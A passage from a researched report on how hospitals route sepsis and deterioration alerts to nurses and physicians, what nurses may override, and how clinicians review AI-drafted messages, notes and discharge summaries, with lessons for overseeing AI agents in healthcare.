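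*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the new version to its own past patients. The new version did better at every site and on every measure. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's results were in line with Epic's own figures, whereas *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models had generally done worse in outside studies than in the company's reports.

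To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last column shows the time from the model's flag to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test in the cases the model caught.

| Health system | Threshold score | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median head start on clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
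| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

A hospital that copied its threshold from another could get far too many alerts or far too few. Even with the right threshold, about three-quarters or more of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The share of false alarms is higher when counted by alert instead of by patient, because the model keeps rescoring the same patients. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that period, and the researchers excluded them.

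Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts system with nine acute care hospitals, without showing clinicians the scores. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases. It also flagged 21.2% of 198,494 visits, and only 11.4% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That works out to about 250 flagged patients a day, roughly 220 of them without sepsis. At every threshold, at most 50% of flagged patients had sepsis.

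These error rates would be tolerable if an alert only prompted someone to look at the patient, but dangerous if it triggered fluids automatically, because most of the people who got the fluids would not have sepsis. A protocol built on such a model therefore needs someone at the bedside who can overrule the alert.

When Wong and colleagues collected usage figures in August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version of the model, while more than 100 organizations still used the weaker first version.

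A commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. It attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as well as the model's failings. At another hospital, a nurse can get into trouble for questioning the same type of alert. The difference lies in the consequences that each hospital and its managers attach to the alerts.

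### TREWS and the value of a quick answer

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University got much higher response rates with a different model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS generated 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. In the rest, they did not agree that the patient had sepsis, or at least not yet, so the high response rate did not mean that clinicians were simply deferring to the system.

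Timing may be part of the explanation. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert, so a doctor could check the warning against the patient. This gives clinicians less early warning but makes the alerts more credible. The developers also attended staff meetings and let clinicians adjust the alert's sensitivity. Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at one of the hospitals, and the physicians said they relied on their own judgment if they disagreed with the system. Several interviewees worried, however, that regulators might use such systems to standardize care even when the clinician disagrees. Something similar happened to Hart, though the pressure came from a charge nurse rather than a regulator.

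TREWS also divides authority by profession. It prompts "providers", meaning clinicians who can place treatment orders, to confirm the alert, dismiss it or pause it until they know more. Nurses have a separate section for their assessment, where they can record why they think an alert is wrong, but closing the alert is a provider's job. This seems sensible as long as a provider reads the assessment promptly. Otherwise, the alert stays active despite the nurse's objection.

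A companion study by Roy Adams and colleagues looked at outcomes among 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick they were, patients were less likely to die in the hospital if a provider confirmed the alert within three hours. According to Medical Xpress (2022), the reduction was larger, 4.5 percentage points, among patients whom the system had also marked as high risk. Several authors disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health, which markets the technology.

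The result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that quick confirmation saved lives. The study didn't randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response, and the fast group may have differed in other ways. On a quiet ward with experienced staff, a doctor is likely to answer the alert quickly and also to start antibiotics, notice complications and call for help sooner. Patients there would do better even if the alert contributed nothing. An alert is also easier to confirm, and the patient easier to treat, when the symptoms are typical. Statistical adjustment can correct for severity that appears in the record, but probably not for how busy the ward was that night. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether having TREWS is better than not having it, because every patient in it had an alert.

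Randomized trials avoid this problem, and they support a more modest claim. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes one with 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, versus 22.5 in the other group. In a trial at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Only the non-randomized sepsis studies in the systematic review reported effects on deaths. Weak designs are common in this field. AHRQ, the US health research agency, reviewed work on sepsis alerts published up to August 2023 and found 36 before-and-after studies without a separate comparison group.

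Even if clinicians' quick confirmation of TREWS alerts led to the better outcomes, that would not support making nurses comply with every alert. Confirming an alert requires a clinician to make a judgment about the patient. A rule that staff must start treatment whenever the alert fires would remove that judgment, and the TREWS studies did not test such a rule.

### The BioButton pilot at UC Davis

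Nurses at UC Davis Health in California raised objections to the BioButton before the hospital introduced it in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. The BioButton is a small sensor worn on the chest that continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. The hospital called it "transformational", according to Scientific American. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there for 17 years and a representative of the California Nurses Association, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion with management before the rollout.

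The nurses asked how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to its alerts. Beebe says that leadership had few clear answers and that she and her colleagues came across as resistant to technology. Managers told them the BioButton could help with early detection of hemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain), a particular risk for patients on that unit. Beebe objected that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke. The earlier signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient, which the BioButton does not measure.

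The pilot went ahead. Beebe says the alerts flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics, and that she often followed up alarms and found nothing wrong. The hospital stopped using the BioButton after about a year. She says nurses were already catching the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis Health says it tested the device alongside existing monitors and decided against adopting it because the alerts offered no clear advantage.

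The two accounts differ more in tone than in substance. In both, the hospital compared the device with what it already had and found too little benefit, though neither account includes figures. The contract gave nurses a right to be heard but no veto, and it is hard to tell how much their objections influenced the outcome. Running the device alongside the old monitors probably mattered more, because patients did not depend on it and the hospital could drop it without leaving a gap in monitoring. A hospital that is willing to end a pilot can remove a poor alert for all patients, which protects more people than a nurse's refusal of a single instruction.

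### What nurses may refuse

The most cited numbers on nurses' authority come from a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, a US union. Advisory Board (2024) reports that among nurses whose facilities use automated predictions of patient outcomes, complications or discharge needs, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment. Of all respondents, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

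A fixed score does no harm if the nurse can record a disagreement and act on it. Nurses can't edit lab results either, and nobody thinks this takes away their judgment. A fixed score does matter if it alone determines the treatment or the number of staff on the ward, and the 40% figure doesn't separate these situations. The union also campaigns on the issue, so its respondents may be more critical than nurses in general. Mills Rodrigo describes the union as more critical of AI than other US unions and notes that it would rather see hospitals hire more nurses.

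National Nurses United says nurses have a right to override AI decisions "within their scope of practice". According to OR Manager (2025), it has staged over 20 demonstrations and wants protection for nurses who override AI recommendations. The American Nurses Association, a professional body, goes further. According to HIT Consultant's summary, its report on AI calls for nurses to be the final authority in all care decisions. That seems hard to put into practice in a hospital, where many treatments need an order from a physician or another prescriber.

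The St. Rose case shows why the narrower version is not enough. Hart could decline to start the fluids, but he could not order the other treatment his patient needed for her dangerously low blood pressure. She got it because a physician happened to be within earshot. A right to refuse is usable only if the nurse can reach a doctor within minutes and everyone understands that the disputed step waits until that doctor has decided. In the terms used for AI agents, the refusal has to lead to an escalation.

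The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, takes up the same problem in its November 2026 report *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026). The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. She had asked not to work that day's shift, but after a week of trying she could not find anyone able to override the AI scheduling system. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

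Wells and Park's inventory of AI tools draws on focus groups with nurses, industry and news sources, and a workshop. These methods can show what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are. For the claim about responsibility, Wells and Park cite the National Nurses United survey and the Scientific American article, so their work adds little independent evidence to either. The AI Now Institute calls its health research "action-oriented" and, like the unions, is arguing for a position.

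One tool the report examines is Timpani, scheduling software that the hospital chain HCA Healthcare developed with the data company Palantir. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarizes Wired's reporting, in which nurses complained that Timpani leaves shifts without enough staff or experienced colleagues. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, said she had requested 50 specific shifts over four months and got different ones more than half the time. HCA responded that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final scheduling decisions.

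Both sides could be right. A nursing leader may have the power to change any schedule but rarely use it, because the software has already filled in hundreds of assignments and checking them takes time. To a nurse, this is hard to distinguish from having no override. Kaiser Permanente, which requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from its central monitoring team, likewise says that decisions remain with care teams. The hospitals say who formally decides, but not how often staff decide against the software or what happens to a nurse who does, which are the facts that would settle the argument.

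Nurses can also try to secure such rights in a union contract, beyond any protection the law gives. The UC Davis contract provided for a discussion before rollout. In New York, nurses won AI protections after a strike that began in January 2026, but the two sides are already in conflict over them. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reported in July that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had cut 12 nurses' jobs and that their union, the New York State Nurses Association, blamed AI. In December, Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) reported the union's allegation that the hospital had broken the contract by giving the work to Datavant, a company that uses AI heavily.

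That dispute is about jobs, not the right to refuse an alert. But a clause on refusals would be at least as hard to enforce, because a grievance can take months and a nurse in Hart's position has a few minutes to decide whether to start the fluids.

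## Paging staff when a patient may be deteriorating

Hart's patient at St. Rose got suitable treatment because a physician happened to overhear an argument. Hospitals can arrange such help in advance with a rapid response team, which goes to ward patients who may be getting dangerously ill. Usually a bedside nurse has to notice the problem and call the team. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes most failures of these teams to their dependence on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. Software can raise it instead, but a person still has to receive the message and act on it.

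### Kaiser's chain from score to bedside

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the Advance Alert Monitor, which the health system Kaiser Permanente runs in its 21 Northern California hospitals. Every hour, a statistical model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It uses lab results, vital signs, existing illnesses and other data from the record. If the risk reaches 8%, the model raises an alert.

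This alert goes to a specially trained nurse who works remotely, and ward staff don't see it. The remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the physician. The physician can move the patient to intensive care early, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. Kaiser first let clinicians at two pilot hospitals see the scores, from 2013, on a dashboard that refreshed every six hours. It later moved the alerts to remote nurses to protect hospital staff from alert fatigue.

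AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) reports that the rapid response nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient, consult the hospital physician and document this with a standard phrase in the record. The remote nurse then checks the chart to make sure it happened. Compliance has consistently been above 90%. The phrase proves only that a nurse documented an assessment on time, but many hospitals don't know whether this happens after their own alerts.

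The rapid response nurses have no regular patients of their own. Kaiser budgeted 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital, exactly enough to keep one on duty around the clock if each works 40 hours a week. The model raises about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 175 ward patients would get around five. The alert threshold keeps that number manageable, but at this setting the model catches only 49% of deteriorations, and ward staff have to catch the rest. The model may still do better than the usual early warning scores, which often detect fewer than 25% of events according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*.

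### The effect on deaths

Kaiser introduced the program at its other 19 hospitals in stages, from August 2016 to January 2019. This let Escobar and colleagues compare patients who set off an alert at hospitals with the program against patients who would have set one off at hospitals that didn't have it yet. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the first of these launches.

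| | Program running | Program not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays in which the patient reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days of reaching it | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Spent time in intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Average stay among survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |

After adjustment for severity of illness, trends over time and other differences, patients in the program were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues estimate that the program prevented about 520 deaths a year (plausible range, 209 to 831).

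This is stronger evidence than the TREWS study of quick confirmation, in which every patient had an alert. But it is not a randomized trial of patients. The order of the first three hospitals was random, and the order of the rest depended on practical considerations. The researchers looked for changes in care that might explain the lower death rate, such as different treatments or more frequent vital-sign checks, and found no clinically significant ones. They could not rule out that a broad change in hospital culture was responsible. An earlier, much smaller randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues found that deterioration alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths.

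The program probably saved lives, but nobody can say how much of the benefit came from the model and how much came from having an experienced nurse on call day and night with no other patients. A hospital that installed a similar model without hiring dedicated nurses would have little reason to expect Kaiser's results.

### A Kaiser nurse's objection

Elven Mitchell is an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California. He told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a centralized monitoring team are false positives and that his colleagues have trouble trusting them. He also said that the policy requiring bedside staff to evaluate every alert pulls nurses away from patients already flagged as high risk. The article doesn't name the system, but it is probably the Advance Alert Monitor. Kaiser replied that care teams make the decisions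 and that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and monitors them continuously.

That reply doesn't dispute Mitchell's estimate, which may be low. In the comparison group, where nobody acted on an alert, 20.9% of stays included intensive care and 14.4% ended in death in the hospital, so at least about 65% of the stays that reached the threshold involved neither. Mitchell's estimate may be lower because it counts an alert as correct if the patient needed any extra attention, and because the remote nurses screen out some of the weakest alerts. A model that alerts at a risk of 8% will produce many false alarms by design. Kaiser accepts them because an unnecessary assessment does much less harm than a missed deterioration.

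Mitchell's point about nurses' time is harder to settle. Escobar and colleagues checked whether patients who never set off an alert did worse once the program started, and their risk of death was about the same (relative risk 0.97). That is reassuring, but it is an average over 19 hospitals, so it can't show what happens on a short-staffed night in Modesto. The data also end in February 2019.

Dropping the requirement could easily make things worse. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which an automated early warning score did not change deaths or intensive care admissions. Clinicians found the alerts excessive, and frontline nurses largely ignored the score. Kaiser could instead let its remote nurses close more alerts after reading the chart, which would save bedside time but miss some patients whose charts look better than they do.

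### Paging the emergency team directly

Some hospitals page staff without having a nurse screen the alerts first. *Detection of Deteriorating Patients on Surgical Wards Outside the ICU* (Heller et al., 2020) studied a system that calculates a warning score on two surgical wards and automatically pages staff when a patient meets preset criteria. The study compared 1,896 patients in the year before the system was introduced with 1,931 patients during a year of its use. Cardiac arrests fell from 5.3 to 2.1 per 1,000 admissions, and unplanned intensive care admissions fell from 3.6% to 3.0%.

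Patients in the second year had longer operations and higher risk ratings, which makes the improvement more impressive. But the rates work out to only about 10 arrests before and 4 after, assuming one admission per patient. If the system had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The study reports the drop as highly statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with these small numbers.

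The main triggers for calling the emergency team were heart tracings that showed no electrical activity (5 cases) or electrical activity without a pulse (8 cases). Both are forms of cardiac arrest. The page could bring help quickly, but if the reading was right, it came too late to prevent the arrest. Kaiser's model, by contrast, gives up to 12 hours' warning. Direct paging seems best suited to emergencies where taking a few minutes to review the chart would do more harm than a false alarm.

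*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) tested a similar arrangement in two ward areas of a UK hospital, where software relayed abnormal vital signs to the rapid response team. The team received 524 notifications with the system, up from 405 before it. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). These numbers are larger than Heller and colleagues' counts of arrests, but this was also a before-and-after study without a separate comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could explain some of the difference.

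### A nurse who phones the emergency doctor

Duke University Hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier attempt at automated warnings had caused alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. The designers therefore sent the new alerts to rapid response nurses. The software shows each emergency patient as a colored card, which is black if the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis and red if the risk is high. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital reviews the chart of every black or red patient and phones the attending physician in the emergency department. The nurse starts tracking treatment only if the physician agrees that the patient needs to be treated for sepsis.

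*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that about 14 patients a day met the criteria and 7 more were at high risk. That implies about 21 calls a day, or one every 70 minutes, for nurses who also have other duties across the hospital.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 8 of the nurses and 7 emergency physicians a few months after the launch. The nurses liked the system. They learned to mention a detail from the chart early in the call to show that they had read it. The physicians were less enthusiastic, and one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Another said that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later. The model uses such signs of clinical suspicion as inputs, as Epic's first sepsis model did. The physicians also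 reported sepsis cases that the system had missed.

Physicians sometimes didn't answer the calls. One nurse said it could take an hour or two to get through if the physician was busy resuscitating someone. Another found it hard to press for antibiotics with doctors who didn't know the nurses or what they did. Some physicians had worried at first that they could be sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. The phone call was meant to make the alert easier to act on, and it probably did, but it also required the nurse and the physician to be free at the same time.

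The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, says the hospital's compliance with the three-hour part of the federal sepsis measure has doubled since the launch. This shows that more patients got the recommended tests and treatments on time, but not that fewer died. Doubling was easier because compliance had been poor before, and Duke introduced staff training and treatment tracking along with the model.

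### Red, yellow and green in Nairobi

AI Consult works in outpatient clinics, and its warnings concern the clinician's decisions as well as the patient's condition. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built it on GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. When a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, the model checks it in the background. A green checkmark means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up warning before continuing, but doesn't have to change anything.

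Small design details determined whether clinicians could use the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early design that checked the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and retracting it was awkward. In another test version, acknowledging one red warning triggered a check of an unfinished section, which produced another red warning, and so on. Penda also relaxed the threshold for warnings about incomplete patient histories, because the warnings were reasonable but called for more documentation than its clinics could manage.

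Penda then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received. Its main measure of adoption was the share of visits "left in red", those that ended with at least one red warning unresolved. At the start, this share was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings were resolving barely more problems than those who couldn't.

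Penda's managers responded by making the software more reliable and cutting its average response time to under three seconds. They also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how their own left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. It is impossible to tell which change mattered most. Part of the drop came from clinicians setting off fewer warnings, since the share of visits that began with a red one fell from 45% to 35%. Toward the end, the clinicians with the most unresolved warnings began leaving more of them unresolved again.

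People may respond to any measure like this by trying to satisfy the software, for example by typing what it checks for. Korom and colleagues therefore had independent physicians rate a sample of visits without knowing who had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, before the adoption work, the reductions were 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. So the adoption work probably improved care, although the physicians rated only written records and agreed only moderately. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote it.

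The warnings also missed many errors. Physicians who rated the visits found a treatment error in 34% of those where the treatment warning ended green, compared with 68% of those where it stayed red, so a green warning did not reliably mean that treatment was safe.

One infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the software issued several red warnings that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when warnings did not always appear properly and Penda did not yet record whether anyone acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain also died after the software issued warnings that the clinician could not see.

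A randomized trial followed from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients at 16 Penda clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool improved written diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial did not show that patients recovered better.

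Experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice attached to red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28% of the time. The response may have been modest partly because the trial, unlike Penda's earlier rollout, added no incentives to use the tool.

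The trial could easily have missed rare but large benefits. A Penda clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and who may need surgery. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospitalization or death would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Deadlines, backups and workload

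The table compares the three systems in which a person reviews an alert before acting on it.

| System | Who gets the alert | Deadline | If nobody acts | What limits the workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor | Remote nurse, then rapid response nurse | Three hours from the alert | The remote nurse checks the chart and follows up | An 8% risk threshold and nurses without regular patients |
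| Sepsis Watch | Rapid response nurse, then emergency physician | Three and six hours from the decision to treat | The patient stays on the nurse's screen | Calls only for black and red cards |
| AI Consult | The clinician seeing the patient | Before the clinician continues | The warning stays red and managers see the rate later | Only red warnings interrupt |

Kaiser's deadline runs from the alert, so it includes the time before anyone responds. According to Duke Health, its timers start later, when a physician decides to treat, so they leave out the hour or two a nurse may spend trying to reach that physician. A hospital that measures this way could report excellent times while patients wait. It would be better to start timing at the alert and name a second physician for the nurse to call if the first doesn't answer within, say, 15 minutes.

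The deadline has to fit the harm that the alert is supposed to prevent. Three hours suits Kaiser because its model predicts deterioration 12 hours ahead, but it would be useless for a patient whose heart has stopped.

An unanswered alert also has to remain visible. The first version of Sepsis Watch let nurses "snooze" a patient, which removed the patient's card from the screen for 12 hours. The designers dropped this feature to keep every patient in view. Clinicians can't miss AI Consult's red warning when it works, but they can dismiss it in a second. Penda could find the cases where they did so only because it recorded what happened after the click.

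Sending alerts to a nurse first can spare doctors many of them. At the hospital in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses passed on about 55% of sepsis alerts to physicians. The designers chose nurses because they open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and never open the chart with the alert. This gives nurses more work, so the hospital has to allow for it in their workloads. In a Canadian evaluation of the CHARTwatch system, charge nurses used the risk information when assigning patients, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. That at least lets them assign fewer patients to the nurse caring for the sickest ones.

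### Using these designs for agents

None of these systems supervises an AI agent, so their results provide little evidence about whether an agent can recognize its own mistakes. AI Consult comes closest because it checks someone's decisions, but that person is a human who also makes the final decision.

The arrangements for answering alerts should carry over much better. A hospital that uses an agent to message patients could copy Kaiser's separate screening nurse, its deadline and its check that someone responded. Penda's experience shows that staff may not act on a sound alert even when it appears on their screen. The hospital should also budget for clinicians' time. If an agent flags 65 cases a month, as in the invented example, and each takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews will take about 22 hours a month.

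Agents also need a rule for unanswered alerts. If no one responds, the agent must either go ahead with an action it has flagged as doubtful or leave the patient waiting. Waiting is usually safer, for example when the action is a change to a drug dose. But if the agent is handling a message about chest pain, waiting is dangerous too, so the hospital needs a backup clinician who will take over the case within minutes.

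## Clinician approval of AI-written messages, notes and orders

A hospital can avoid the problem of unanswered alerts by requiring a clinician to accept each AI-written message, note or order before it is released. Liu and Liu's scale calls this approval before release, level A2. The clinician may still accept a draft without reading it properly.

Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) reproduces an April article in which hospital leaders described their rules to Becker's Hospital Review. Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer of UCHealth in Colorado, said AI there can "strongly recommend and prebuild orders, but a clinician must click 'accept'". UCHealth's agents do administrative work such as scheduling, have no access to ordering, and can be shut off immediately by the hospital. Zane attributed the limit to regulation, liability and culture, not to the models'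 abilities, and expects agents to "earn" autonomy after a trial period in the background. Utah is taking a similar staged approach to AI prescription renewals.

Yale New Haven Health requires human involvement in all clinical decision support. It will let administrative agents run on their own, with periodic audits, once they pass set benchmarks. Kathy Azeez-Narain of Hoag, a two-hospital network in California that had not yet deployed agents, said that when AI influences a care decision, "the physician owns that outcome". None of these leaders gave figures on how carefully clinicians read what they accept.

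### What the clinician sees

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen with the patient's message at the top and the AI's draft reply below it. The clinician can edit the draft or start from a blank reply. Comparing the message with the draft can reveal that the draft doesn't answer the patient's question, but not that it conflicts with a lab result elsewhere in the record.

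AI software drafts visit notes from a recording of the conversation between clinician and patient. It writes separate sections, such as the history of the illness and the treatment plan, and the clinician chooses which to insert into the record. Because the clinician was in the room, they can check the draft against their memory of the visit, at least for a few hours.

Summaries of a hospital stay are harder to check because they condense many days of notes, some by other doctors. Stanford (2026) reports that writing a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes and that its researchers built an agent, MedAgentBrief, to help. According to TechTarget, the agent writes a first draft from the patient's history and latest note, revises it against the other notes in date order and adds citations. Doctors get a new version by email every night. The *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary*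 has a control for showing the citations. The citations should make it quicker to check a doubtful sentence, but they don't show what the summary leaves out.

### Planted errors in patient messages

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that they asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. One draft had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

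In PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors checked AI-written drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 of the doctors missed each error. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

These figures also show that doctors can edit a draft without catching its errors. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least one in five edited the faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated every edit as a sign of careful review would wrongly credit those doctors with catching the error.

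The doctors also did not realize how poorly they had done. Afterward, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

The study simulated outpatient care, and doctors may read more carefully when a real patient is waiting for the answer. All 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, so it is also unclear how many would have missed the child's ketoacidosis when writing a reply from scratch. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts contained errors. A better AI would make far fewer, and Biro and colleagues suspect that people become less vigilant after a run of error-free drafts.

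### How often clinicians use and change drafts

The table shows what clinicians did with AI drafts in real work. The message studies come from Hu and colleagues' review.

| What the AI drafted | Setting | Sample | What clinicians did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | Primary and specialty care | 21,323 drafts | Used 12% |
| Replies to patients | Primary care and digestive disease clinics | 9,621 drafts | Used 20% on average |
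| Replies to patients | Primary care and three specialties | About 10,000 drafts | Used 17.5% overall and 35.8% in a follow-up period that added nurses |
| Hospital course summaries | One inpatient unit at Stanford | 384 discharges | Used AI text in 57% |
| Visit notes | Outpatient clinics at UC Davis | 960 notes | Left 14.9% unedited |
| Nursing handovers | Hospitals in Taiwan | All handovers over three months | Revised 51% to 86%, depending on hospital, shift and month |

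In the third message study, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing, far below the rates in Biro and colleagues' simulation, probably partly because doctors with a real inbox can ignore a poor draft and write their own reply. Clinicians who discard four out of five message drafts are not accepting everything the AI writes, but a low rate of use is weak evidence that they check drafts carefully. Clinicians in one of the pilots complained about the drafts' tone and relevance as well as their accuracy, and a doctor who discards a draft because of its tone may never have checked its facts.

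Clinicians have good reason to check the drafts. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, also in Hu and colleagues' review, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the rate may well be lower today.

The 57% figure for hospital summaries comes from Stanford's own pilot of MedAgentBrief, which ran from August to October 2025 and was published in JAMA Network Open in May 2026. Doctors gave feedback on 100 of the 1,274 summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in 2. They thought 88 would have posed no risk of harm even without edits, and one was likely to cause moderate harm. These ratings are encouraging, but most of the feedback concerned summaries the doctors had chosen to use, and doctors can only report the errors they notice.

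In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at UC Davis rated 356 AI-drafted notes from their own clinic visits. In 19 of them (5.3%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One note included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it. If the rate was the same across all 7,545 notes in the pilot, about 400 contained such an error.

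Doctors left 14.9% of notes unedited, but many of these probably needed no changes, since doctors gave 68% of the rated notes a perfect score. The differences between doctors are harder to explain. One changed an average of 1.9% of the AI's words and another changed 69.3%. Part of this comes from specialty, since ear, nose and throat doctors edited much more than family doctors, and part is surely personal style. Even so, some of these doctors must be reviewing notes much more thoroughly than others.

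When clinicians do edit, they mostly correct substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medications, and only 7% involved tone or expressions of certainty. One clinician changed a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg. This is good evidence that approval catches some errors. The study can't show what share of errors approval catches, because it used notes that clinicians had edited and looked only at what changed.

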